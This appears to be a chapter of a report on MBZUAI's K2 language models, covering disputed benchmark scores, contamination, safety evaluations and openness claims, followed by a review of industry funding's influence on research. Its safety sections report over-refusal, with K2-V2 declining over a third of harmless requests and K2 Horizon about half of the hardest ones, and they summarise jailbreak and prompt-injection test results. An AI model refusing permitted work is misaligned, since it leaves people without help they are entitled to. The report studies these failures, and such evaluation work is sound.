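Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026) presents Apertus as a large step towards public AI, an alternative to models that companies control. Public funding removes the need to sell anything and has kept the project going beyond a single paper, but how long this support will last is less certain. The team plans Apertus 2.0 for 2027, but the July announcement gives a roadmap and no budget. Other scientists also need time on Alps, and training the first 70B model again would occupy more than a third of its GPUs for about three months.

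## K2: Abu Dhabi's university models and the dispute over their scores

Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which took part in the Vicuna project, now builds its own large models under the name K2. They are unrelated to Kimi K2 and K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI makes. The K2 models have improved quickly, and the newest come with most of their training data. But researchers at ETH Zurich found serious faults in the scores of K2-Think, the first K2 model to attract wide attention.

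### Who builds K2

MBZUAI set up its Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) in May 2025. IFM has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, according to MBZUAI (2026). Its founder, Eric Xing, is also the university's president and a corresponding author of the K2 papers. Anyone who took a complaint about a K2 paper to the university's president would therefore be complaining to one of the people responsible for the paper.

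IFM works closely with two companies. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, launched K2-Think jointly with the university, and Cerebras, an American chipmaker, provided the hardware for the public version. MBZUAI (2026) named both companies alongside IFM when it announced K2 Think V2.

MBZUAI also has close ties to the state. The chair of its trustees, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, is a member of Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, as the university mentioned when it launched K2-Think. The university is also training 80,000 federal employees to use AI agents. In its announcements, it presents each K2 model as proof of the country's leadership in AI, so a high score has political value as well as scientific interest.

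### How K2-Think answers a question

In *K2-Think*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) started from Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-32B and fine-tuned it on an existing collection of long reasoning examples. They then used reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the method used in Tülu 3, on about 92,000 problems from Guru, a data set IFM had helped build. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning added only about 5% on AIME 2024, an American maths competition, compared with nearly 40% when the team applied it directly to the base model.

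The name K2-Think covers more than this model. When someone asks a question, the system takes three steps:

1. A second language model picks out the key concepts and writes a plan, without giving an answer.
2. The 32-billion-parameter model reads the question and the plan, and writes three separate answers.
3. Another language model compares the answers in pairs and discards the worse one each time, until one is left.

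Cerebras's chips produced about 2,000 tokens a second, compared with about 200 on ordinary cloud hardware, so users waited 16 seconds for a 32,000-token answer instead of nearly three minutes.

The third step is called best-of-n sampling, here with n = 3. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of n attempts is right is

P(at least one right) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

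If a model solves a problem half the time, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts is correct is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. A perfect selector would raise the score on such problems from 50% to 87.5%, while one that chose at random would leave it at 50%. Real selectors fall in between. Selection doesn't change the score on problems the model always solves or never solves.

Best-of-three is a reasonable way to build a product, but it becomes a problem when a developer compares the result with models that answer once. Cheng and colleagues said that K2-Think, with just 32 billion parameters, matched or surpassed much larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1. That count excludes the planner and the selector, and they didn't give the name or size of either in their description of the system.

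### The critique from ETH Zurich

ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, a computer science research group, answered with *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think*. The lab made four main objections:

- At least 87 of the 173 problems from Omni-MATH, the largest of the four maths tests, were in K2-Think's training data.
- About 22% of the problems in the coding test were there too.
- K2-Think chose the best of three answers, with help from another model, while its rivals gave one.
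- The paper had tested some rivals in weaker versions or settings than they deserved.

ETH Zurich is also a developer and had released Apertus that same month, so a lab there might have had a motive to find fault with another university's model. Whatever the lab's motives, anyone can check the overlap, because Cheng and colleagues used public training data and public tests. People outside OpenAI cannot run the same check on its models.

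Finding the Omni-MATH problems in the training data proves that K2-Think was exposed to them, but not how much this raised its score. The model solved 60.7% of the problems, or about 105 of 173. If it solved 70% of the 87 leaked problems, it would have solved only 51% of the other 86, which would be the fairer estimate of its ability. The simplest remedy would have been to publish the score on those 86 alone. The risk is well known in this kind of training. *Reasoning or Memorization*, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, links unreliable results from reinforcement learning to contamination.

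The paper's own results support the third objection. Cheng and colleagues tested their model without its planner and selector, and reported those scores separately from the main comparison. The table shows both sets of scores together. The last two columns average the four tests, the first weighted by the number of problems and the second counting each test equally.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Omni-MATH | Average by problem | Average by test |
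|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Think, full system | 90.8 | 81.2 | 73.8 | 60.7 | 68.0 | 76.6 |
| K2-Think, one answer, no plan | 86.3 | 77.7 | 66.5 | 56.7 | 63.6 | 71.8 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron 32B | 87.1 | 82.7 | 67.3 | 58.9 | 65.8 | 74.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 89.6 | 84.6 | 81.9 | 57.8 | 67.2 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.9 | 82.5 | 83.5 | 53.2 | 64.4 | 77.8 |

When K2-Think generates only one answer and doesn't plan first, it scores lower on all four tests than Nemotron, an NVIDIA model of the same size. Its lead over Nemotron in the paper came from planning and generating multiple answers, steps that could have been added to Nemotron as well.

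The fourth objection is harder to settle from the paper. Cheng and colleagues labelled OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 as running at "high" reasoning effort but gave no level for GPT-OSS, which also has adjustable effort. They also wrote that K2-Think beat GPT-OSS 20B on the coding test by 63.97 to 42.20, but in their own table GPT-OSS 20B scored 73.22, and 42.20 is a Qwen model's score. GPT-OSS 20B was therefore about nine points ahead of K2-Think, even though K2-Think had been trained on some of the test problems.

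### A lead of two problems

The choice of average decided whether K2-Think led the open models. AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 have 30 problems each and Omni-MATH has 173, which makes 263. The paper's average gives every problem the same weight:

(30 × 90.83 + 30 × 81.24 + 30 × 73.75 + 173 × 60.73) / 263 = 67.99

GPT-OSS 120B scores 67.20 by the same calculation. If each test counts equally, K2-Think scores 76.6 and GPT-OSS 120B scores 78.5, and DeepSeek V3.1 also moves ahead of K2-Think.

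Counting every problem equally is reasonable in principle, because one lucky answer in a 30-problem competition moves its score by more than three points. But this average gives 66% of the weight to Omni-MATH, the only one of the four tests on which K2-Think beat both larger models. Omni-MATH was also the one with half its problems in the training data.

K2-Think's lead of 0.79 points amounts to about two problems out of 263. The model had already seen 87 of the problems, and if that earned it just three extra correct answers, it would not have led without them. The headline comparison is therefore very weak evidence that a 32-billion-parameter model had matched one of 120 billion. K2-Think was still a strong maths model for its size, though a slightly better one already existed.

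The developers do not seem to have published a direct reply to the SRI Lab. Their later models are the nearest thing to one.

### How safe the first K2-Think was

The description of K2-Think's training data covers maths, code, science, instruction following and general conversation, but no separate safety examples. The team tested safety after training, on 23 public tests with 100 cases each, and grouped the scores into four averages:

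| Area | Score | Weakest test |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing high-risk requests | 0.83 | Physical safety, 0.49 |
| Staying safe over a conversation | 0.89 | DICES350, 0.73 |
| Cybersecurity and data protection | 0.56 | Protecting the system prompt, 0.35 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.72 | Hidden instructions (LatentJailbreak), 0.37 |
| Overall | 0.75 | |

The overall score is also 0.75 when all 23 tests count equally, but individual scores range from 0.35 to 0.99. K2-Think scored 0.56 on HarmBench, failing on 44 of 100 harmful requests, and 0.47 on a test of whether it would assist with cyberattacks.

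With only 100 cases, some of any score is luck. The usual 95% margin of error for a score p from n cases is

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

For HarmBench, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 100), or about ten percentage points, so the model's true rate on requests of this kind could plausibly be from 46% to 66%. The cyberattack score has a similar margin, so the nine-point gap between the two could easily be chance. When two models are each tested on a different sample of 100 cases, a gap of up to about 14 points could also be chance if their scores are near the middle of the scale. The overall score draws on 2,300 cases, which reduces its margin to roughly two points.

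The HarmBench result is poor even allowing for sampling error, since 66% would still be low for requests that were not disguised. The scoring may differ from the tests of Apertus and Tülu, however. Cheng and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses on physical risks, cyberattacks and indirect jailbreaks, and said they were working on the public version. Security researchers also reported jailbreaking K2-Think soon after its launch. The paper gives no over-refusal rate, though MBZUAI later said the model had refused too much.

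### K2-V2 and K2 Think V2

In December 2025 IFM replaced the Qwen base with its own. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens, mostly English, with Arabic as the main other language. The model is fully open, which K2-Think could not be because Alibaba had not published Qwen's training data.

The reasoning version followed on January 27, 2026. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) says that the team removed test questions from Guru, added new science problems and posted the cleaned data. It does not mention the ETH critique, but it deals with the first objection. The developers also stopped relying on best-of-three. The model card, IFM's *K2-Think-V2*, gives single-answer scores averaged over 16 runs:

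| Test | K2-Think, one answer | K2-Think, full system | K2 Think V2, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 77.7 | 81.2 | 90.4 |
| HMMT 2025 | 66.5 | 73.8 | 84.8 |

The new model beat the old system without its helpers, though it has more than twice as many parameters. The model card omits Omni-MATH, so readers cannot see how the new model performs on the test that caused most of the dispute.

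An outside company, Artificial Analysis, also tested K2 Think V2. The model scored four points higher than K2-V2 on the company's overall index. On a test of factual knowledge, the hallucination rate, or how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the correct one, fell from 89% to 52%. That rate is still high, but an independent result is more credible than another score reported by the developers.

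MBZUAI calls K2 Think V2 "100% sovereign" and says that it uses only data IFM curated, but IFM still relied on foreign models, as the Apertus team did. *K2-V2* reports that a model from the French company Mistral wrote about 950 billion words of question-and-answer text for the pre-training data, and the new science problems came from an NVIDIA collection. IFM chose the material and did the training, which gives it far more control than it had with Qwen.

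Safety testing stayed in-house:

| Area | Safety rate | Developers' risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Content and public safety | 98.20% | Low |
| Truthfulness and reliability | 97.98% | Low |
| Societal alignment | 97.25% | Low |
| Data and infrastructure | 83.00% | Critical |

The last area covers privacy, personal information and physical safety. The developers rated the risk "Critical" and released the model anyway. The announcement says there is "room for improvement" in physical safety and in preventing leaks of personal information. It does not explain what the rating means or what result would have delayed the release. The terms of use make users solely responsible for what they do with the model.

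These four rates average 94%, compared with 75% for the first K2-Think, but the difference does not measure progress because the four areas have changed since 2025, although the model card still uses the name "Safety-4". Jailbreaks, on which the first model scored 72%, are no longer a separate area. MBZUAI also says that V2 resolved the earlier over-refusal, but the announcement again gives no rate. The 89.5% refusal rate for requests to write exploits, programs that attack security flaws, is better evidence of improvement.

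### K2 Horizon and its missing data

K2 Horizon, released on September 3, 2026, is a set of six models ranging from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. The smallest is meant for devices such as watches. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model, which is divided into many parts and uses only some of them, totaling about 23 billion parameters, for each token.

MBZUAI's launch announcement names several hosting partners, including Cerebras and Amazon's cloud service, but no funder or budget. The six models needed about 8.4 × 10²⁴ calculations, a quarter more than the 70-billion-parameter Apertus, by the common rule of thumb that pre-training takes six calculations per active parameter per token. This would cost around $15 million with equally efficient chips at the same $2 per GPU-hour. The real cost must have been much higher, because the estimate leaves out experiments, later training,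 salaries and generating about ten trillion tokens of synthetic text.

The comparisons with other models are fairer than they were in 2025. IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, the card for a compressed version of the flagship, takes rivals' scores from Artificial Analysis where it can and gives the reasoning effort used for several of them. It also shows GLM-5.2, a Chinese model twice the size, beating K2 Horizon on 14 of the 17 measures that list both, a result that a team trying only to look good would have left out. Artificial Analysis gave the flagship 47 on its index, 30 points above its predecessor, in a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026).

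Some of the launch claims still went beyond the evidence. The announcement said a new way of generating text made the models roughly three times as fast. The later technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), gives a speedup of at most 2.2 times, for a single user of the 7-billion-parameter model, and 1.5 times when 64 requests run together.

The claim of openness was also premature. MBZUAI said that every model came with its weights, code, training data and methods, and Hector Liu, who directs IFM's Silicon Valley lab, invited developers to "verify every claim we make along the way". Cornelißen (2026) tried to do so the next day in *K2 Horizon*, written for the German site KIberblick, and found that the links to the training data led to an access error and that the data sets were not on IFM's public list. The flagship's model card said that its intermediate versions, data and training code "will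 be released", while the card for the 7-billion-parameter model described them as already public. The weights were available under the Apache 2.0 licence, so the flagship was open-weight at that point, although its makers called it fully open.

IFM has since delivered most of what it promised. By November, *K2-Horizon* listed 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 saved versions of the models, logs from 58 training runs and 17 collections of code. The main exception is the data for the middle and final stages of training. IFM published the programs that produced it, which others would have to run to get similar data. Anyone with enough storage can now repeat the SRI Lab's kind of search for test questions in the data from the earlier stages.

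### The safety results that came two months later

Neither the launch announcement nor the flagship's model card included any safety results. Those results first appeared in the November report, so people who adopted K2 Horizon in September did so without them. The models' reinforcement learning does not seem to have addressed safety, since none of the flagship's five specialised training runs was devoted to it. The runs covered search, office work, tool use, science and following instructions.

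The tests themselves are far more thorough than those of 2025. IFM used 88 English tests with up to 200 prompts each, for a total of 16,458 answers per model, and ran the same tests on K2-V2 and two Chinese models. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, judged all the answers. Higher scores are better in every row:

| Area | Tests | K2-V2 | K2 Horizon 375B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks | 20 | 96.7 | 91.8 |
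| Cybersecurity and privacy | 9 | 91.1 | 82.8 |
| Answering harmless requests | 10 | 63.7 | 80.0 |
| All areas | 88 | 90.1 | 90.1 |

The tie in the last row depends partly on how many tests each area has. K2 Horizon gained an average of 16.3 points on ten over-refusal tests, or 163 points in total. It lost an average of 4.9 points on 20 jailbreak tests and 8.3 on nine cybersecurity tests, or about 173 in total. The new model would have come out ahead with a few more over-refusal tests, or behind with a few more jailbreak tests. *K2-Horizon* warns against reading either overall score as "safer", which is a better use of an average than in the 2025 maths table.

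K2-V2 failed to answer more than a third of the harmless requests. K2 Think V2 was trained further from K2-V2, so its rate may be lower, but K2-V2's result makes the claim in January that over-refusal had been resolved harder to accept without a measured rate. Over-refusal remains a problem in K2 Horizon. The flagship wrongly declined about half of the prompts in the two hardest harmless sets.

It also scored 76% on the cyberattack test, up from 47% for the first K2-Think. If the two teams scored the answers the same way, that gain is too large to be explained by sampling error. On prompt injection, where hidden text tries to override the model's instructions, the score fell from 77% to 70.5%, which could be due to chance.

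All six sizes share the main weaknesses, including over-refusal and vulnerability to prompt injection and to jailbreaks that give the model a persona. *K2-Horizon* attributes these weaknesses to the training recipe, since making the model larger did not help. The smallest model still refused 87% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 98% for the flagship, but it was much worse at recognising physical dangers and at resisting a user's false beliefs.

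All these scores come from prompts fixed in advance, so no attacker could adapt to the model's replies, and IFM expects the results to be optimistic for that reason. The scores also depend on a single model's judgment, though IFM instructed it to work out what each answer contained before comparing it with the request, which should keep it from marking refusals as harmful.

IFM also tested K2 Horizon as an agent that used a browser, files and code. Of the 311 tasks, 194 were openly malicious requests and 57 were harmless. Only 40 hid malicious instructions in material the agent read, with ten in each of four areas. With so few tasks per area, an agent that fails a quarter of the time would still pass all ten about once in 18 attempts.

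### Tests written for the Emirates

Four more tests concern the United Arab Emirates. The first consists of 200 harmful requests about its government bodies, royal family, charities and critical infrastructure. K2 Horizon refused 199, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each refused 192. *K2-Horizon* suggests that the Chinese models did not recognise some of the requests as harmful because they lacked regional context. That may be right, but a single score for 23 kinds of harm cannot show which kinds made the difference, and refusing to help plan the sabotage of a desalination plant is very different from refusing to write an unflattering article about a prince.

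The second test asks leading questions about subjects that are controversial in the country, and here a refusal is not the ideal answer. K2 Horizon declined 12% of the questions and answered 71% in a fully neutral way, according to the judge. K2-V2 scored higher overall for neutrality, 0.856 to 0.818, but only because it declined 29.5% of the questions and the scoring counts a refusal as balanced. IFM points this out and considers the newer model's behaviour better.

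DeepSeek-R1-Safe's published results combine political content and ordinary harm in one total. IFM separates them at least partly, and it counts failing to answer a political question as a fault. But IFM chose the questions and the standard of balance itself, and it is based at a university whose chairman of trustees sits on the government's AI council.

The last two tests measure factual knowledge. K2 Horizon got 92.2% right on one, which covers public figures and is based on Wikipedia. It got 66.5% on the other, which draws on a private collection of information about the country's leadership that is unlikely to have been in any model's training data. Kimi K3 scored higher on both.

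## What industry money does to academic research

In every case so far, a company or a state supplied something the researchers could not easily replace. Huawei provided the chips for DeepSeek-R1-Safe, NVIDIA pays part of Ai2's largest award, and Zico Kolter heads a department at Carnegie Mellon while advising the safety company he co-founded. A single project can't show whether a partner's interests changed the work, because nobody can rerun it with different funding. Several teams have instead compared hundreds or thousands of papers with and without company ties.

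These teams are looking for signs of capture, in which a funder's or partner's interests shape what researchers study, build or report. There are four main routes:

- A company pays for some questions and ignores others.
- It controls the chips, models or data that a researcher needs.
- Its contract lets it review, delay or block a paper.
- Researchers hope to work for it, or have built a career on its support.

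None of these requires anyone to falsify a result.

### How common company ties are

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, looked up the funding of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. The title refers to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit friendly scientists. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could trace, 77 (52%) had at some point received a grant or award from one of 14 large technology companies. When they also counted graduate fellowships and past jobs, including internships, the share rose to 84%.

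The other 118 professors had published too little about their funding to classify. If none of them had company grants, the 52% would fall to 29%, and if all of them did, it would rise to 73%. Among professors who had written about AI ethics, 58% had direct company funding (19 of 33), the same share as among everyone who worked on AI (48 of 83), so there is no evidence here that companies favoured ethicists. Abdalla and Abdalla did not claim to show deliberate influence, and they warned that four elite universities may not represent the rest.

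Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson examined resources for AI research in a 2023 article in *Science*. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a summary from MIT IDE, a centre where two of them worked, says that companies increasingly dominate in computing power, large data sets and skilled researchers. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. The share of papers at leading conferences with a company co-author grew from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. These figures are old, but companies still build nearly all notable models.

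Newer studies give very different figures for industry funding, depending on what they count. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) searched the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. They found company funding in 4% of papers from 2016, 11% from 2020 and 9% from 2022. These are minimum figures, since authors do not always acknowledge their funders.

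In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) examined authors' employers. Of 58,687 papers on language processing, 27.65% had at least one author from a company, and the yearly share peaked at 36% in 2022. Only 2.7% came entirely from companies, so about a quarter of all the papers combined company and academic affiliations. Bosten and Kleinberg classify every paper with a company author as having a conflict of interest, but they do not claim that each one is biased.

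Universities work with companies less often in AI as a whole than these conferences suggest. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, studied roughly 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025. Universities produced the most papers, but they wrote fewer with companies than they would have if authors had picked their partners at random. The study used a language model to classify employers, and the model classified 87% of a test sample correctly.

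### Choice of topic

Companies and universities do study different things. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared generative AI papers from five leading AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for words associated with risks in everyday use, and divided the credit for each paper according to its authors' employers:

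| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 |

Companies wrote nine papers on medicine, but would have written about 23 if they had given it the same share of their attention as universities did. They wrote twice as many papers as expected on the same basis about factual and coding errors, which make a product noticeably worse for customers. Companies also devoted more of their research to safety and reliability overall (16%, compared with 12% at universities), mostly to alignment and testing before release.

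The comparison shows which topics companies prefer, and so where their money might draw academics, but it doesn't show that this has happened. Universities also neglected these risks. Only 6% of their papers were on the high-risk subjects combined, compared with 4% of companies' papers.

*Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) also offers some evidence against a strong effect on research topics. Yamauchi and Katsurai classified 20,549 papers from two major AI conferences. The joint industry-academia papers, most of them led by academics, did not differ significantly in content from other papers. But a comparison of broad content could easily miss a narrower question or a softer conclusion.

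A company can also change what a field finds without changing anyone's mind, by funding researchers whose honest work already suits it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this industrial selection. Suppose 50 researchers use a method that finds harm in 20% of their studies, and another 50 use one that finds it in 60%. If each publishes one paper, 40% of the papers report harm. If a company's grants let the first group publish twice as much, the share falls to 33%, even though no researcher has changed methods.

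The clearest evidence of a difference in topics comes from research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and found that 49% had ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X through recent funding, joint work or employment. These ties were unusually common in work on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in work on how the platforms operate. This pattern suits the companies because it puts more attention on users than on products. Industry ties may have changed what researchers studied, or companies may have funded people who already preferred those questions, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

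### Access to models, chips and data

A company that controls something researchers need can influence a study without paying for it. The 2025 essay by Bak-Coleman and colleagues describes how Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many academics used to study its platforms. X told some researchers to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month. In a large study of the 2020 US election, Meta chose academic leaders who already had ties to the company, and it had to approve every experiment. The project's outside observer called this arrangement "independence by permission".

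Meta also supplied data to an earlier academic programme, Social Science One. After researchers had published several papers, it emerged that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences Meta had identified. Nothing indicates that the omission was deliberate, but the researchers had no other data to check Meta's against.

AI researchers depend on companies in much the same way when they study how people use a chatbot. Strauss and colleagues point out that only the developer sees the users' conversations, incident reports and internal test results. Open-weight models reduce this dependence but provide no records of how the public uses commercial products.

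### Control over publication

Contracts are the most direct route for industry influence and the hardest to study, because they are usually private. In medicine, ethics committees keep clinical trial plans, called protocols, which often describe the agreement with the company. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) covers 647 protocols for trials with company involvement that committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003.

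Of the 456 protocols that mentioned publication, 393 (86%) gave the company a right to review papers or to block them. The wording was often too vague to tell which, so the share of papers that companies could block may be lower than 86%. A right to check for trade secrets is much less worrying than a right to suppress a result. Of the 268 published trials for which the terms were available, 197 did not mention them in the paper. Another 25 papers suggested that the authors were free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of these contained restrictions.

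There seems to be no similar count for AI. Strauss and colleagues describe corporate approval of papers as typical of academic partnerships, but give no figures. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked instructions telling Google's own scientists to "strike a positive tone". They would also affect academics who co-write papers with those scientists, but are not evidence of how Google treats academics who receive its grants.

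### Careers

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that 21% of new AI PhDs in North America went to companies in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. A professor who criticizes a major employer may therefore worry about students' job prospects as well as the next grant. This pressure is plausible, but the hiring figures are not evidence that anyone gave in to it. Comparing the same researchers' work before and after they join a company, as Bosten and Kleinberg suggest, would provide better evidence.

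Company support can also affect who becomes influential. In the 2026 study by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, only 21% of the 1,210 authors had company ties, but those with six or more papers in the sample almost always did. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support. Of the academics who edited these papers for the journals, 34% had company ties, and none of the published papers disclosed those ties. Strong researchers probably attract companies, and company data probably also helps researchers publish in famous journals.

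### What medicine has measured

None of the AI studies above measured whether company money makes results more favourable to the company. Medicine has much better evidence on this, because there are thousands of drug trials on similar questions, with named funders. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing trials sponsored by manufacturers with other trials. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

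The review reports risk ratios. A risk ratio here is the share of company-sponsored trials with a given outcome divided by the share of other trials with it:

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product appears effective | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Overall conclusion favours the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Favourable findings on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 | Very low |
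| Conclusions agree with results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 | – |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50% of independent trials found a product effective, about 64% of company trials would. The interval for harms runs from well below 1 to well above it, so the evidence doesn't show whether sponsorship affects those findings.

The extra 14 percentage points would not all be the effect of money, because nobody assigned the trials to sponsors at random. A company may mainly pay for large trials of drugs that already look promising, and honest trials of those drugs would be expected to succeed more often. It may also compare its drug with a weak alternative, measure something that is easy to improve, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

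Poor technique does not explain the gap. The reviewers found no difference in how the trials randomised patients or followed them up. Company trials were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who received which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the usual quality checks miss a bias.

The last row of the table supports them, because choosing promising drugs could explain better results but not why the written conclusions match those results less often. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for medical researchers, cites a similar finding. Trials with for-profit funding had 5.3 times the odds of recommending the new drug as the treatment of choice, even after adjustment for how well the drug had worked.

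It would be a mistake to apply the 1.27 figure to AI, where the bias could be larger or smaller than in drug trials. It might be larger because an AI developer can choose among hundreds of benchmarks and run them many times in private. But outsiders can rerun a benchmark on a downloaded model in an afternoon, while repeating a drug trial takes years, and that might reduce the bias.

### Three replies

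Academics who work with companies often justify this by saying that the companies supply resources no grant covers. For the largest models this is mostly true. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson put US government spending on non-military AI at $1.5 billion in 2021, compared with more than $340 billion by companies worldwide. Apertus shows that a public supercomputer can replace a company's chips, but few universities have access to such a machine.

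The reply is weaker for ordinary research. From 2018 to 2022, public bodies or nonprofits funded 51% of the papers in Gnewuch and Ruas's sample, and companies funded 10%. Company-funded papers were more likely to be highly cited (12%, compared with 4% for papers with other funding), perhaps because of better equipment, stronger researchers or more publicity. Bosten and Kleinberg cite an Italian study in which research output rose with industry funding, but only up to a point. A partner whose help is essential may still influence the work.

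Others point out that people with company funding do publish results that hurt their funders. The 2026 social media study is an example. One of its authors had worked on a $50,000 Meta grant, and a research centre to which two of them belong had received money and cloud credits from Microsoft. They disclosed these ties in the paper, which criticises both companies' influence. In medicine, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 24 of 303 trials funded entirely by industry did not favour the sponsor.

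These examples show that company money does not dictate every result. But the other 279 trials, or 92%, did favour the sponsor, which is consistent with a large bias. A tenured professor may also risk less by being independent than an employee does. Bak-Coleman and colleagues wrote in a 2025 essay that Google fired the researcher Timnit Gebru after she refused to retract work on problems with large language models.

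The third reply is that governments apply pressure too. *He who pays the piper calls the tune* (McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues, 2021) surveyed researchers from 208 trials of ways to improve diet, exercise, sexual health and similar behaviour. Half responded, and 18% of those who answered the relevant questions said a funder had tried to suppress or change their findings. The most common complaint was that a funder was reluctant to publish an unfavourable result.

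| Funder | Authors reporting pressure |
|---|---|
| Government departments and similar agencies | 28% |
| Government agencies that only fund research | 19% |
| Companies | 0% |
| Charities | 0% |

This supports the reply, although the sample was too small to establish that departments were worse than research agencies. The zero for companies offers little reassurance because few of the trials had company funding and the survey could only find published trials. The table also suggests that state money may be safer when it comes through a body with no policy of its own to defend. A ministry that wants its programme to succeed has a stake in the result, much as a company does.

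### Which safeguards work

Disclosure is the easiest and most common safeguard, but it helps only if researchers comply, and many do not. In the 2026 social media study, 42% of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests had ties covered by the journals' rules. The real share is probably higher, because when the team compared editors' CVs with public records, the records showed only 14% of the years in which companies had funded the editors. Disclosure did not clearly improve over time.

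AI research has similar gaps in disclosure. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that five of an AI policy article's 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta and a co-founder of Databricks, had undisclosed ties to companies. When Bosten and Kleinberg wrote in 2025, the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the leading conferences on language processing, did not require authors to disclose conflicts of interest.

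Two papers contain useful disclosure statements. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) answers a checklist that asks about free computing and access to models as well as money. One author works for a bank, and a Swiss public grant paid the roughly $70 that the team spent on using models. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) goes further by naming the recommendations that could bring business to two companies connected with the work, so readers can be more sceptical of those recommendations. Abdalla and Abdalla do not think disclosure is enough and prefer ending or severely limiting the financial relationship.

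A contract can protect researchers more directly by giving them all the data and the final decision to publish. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors advises researchers to avoid agreements that interfere with either. Kasenda and colleagues found that, among trial protocols that mentioned publication, 25 of 39 academic-run trials (64%) had no restrictions on publishing, compared with 14 of 417 company-run trials (3%). Academic control may not have caused the difference, since companies may care less about trials they do not run. Still, companies sometimes support research without demanding a say over the paper.

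Pooled funding puts money from several sources into one fund, so that no single donor controls a project. The nearest evidence comes from the medical trials, where 80% of those with both industry and other funding favoured the sponsor, compared with 92% of those funded by industry alone. But mixed funding for one trial is not the same as a common fund, and the two groups of trials may have differed in other ways.

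A common research fund needs independent people to choose the projects, as well as several donors. American tobacco companies created the Council for Tobacco Research, which had distinguished scientific advisers and had spent more than $130 million by 1986. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, the people who decided on its grants were usually lawyers, and they rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous.

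Researchers who preregister a study publish their questions and planned analysis before they collect the data. This makes it harder to choose a flattering measure afterwards, as long as they follow the plan. One of the preregistered studies of Meta and the 2020 election disclosed about three dozen departures from its plan. During the study, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which the published papers did not at first mention.

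A company can also apply different standards in different studies. The election researchers found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, but they treated the result as not significant because the p-value was 0.076 after correction for multiple tests. In its own research on the benefits of Facebook for well-being, Meta had accepted p-values up to 0.1. The correction was good practice, but preregistering one study does not hold a company to the same standard in another.

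In a rough comparison of the most-cited medical trials, results favoured the sponsor in 90% of those with a public protocol and 84% of those without one, a difference that could easily be chance. Publishing a plan at least lets others see when researchers depart from it. A model developer could do this by naming its tests, judge and method of averaging before the final evaluation. MBZUAI could not then have waited to see the scores before choosing the average that put K2-Think ahead, although it could still have tried the tests privately before registering them.

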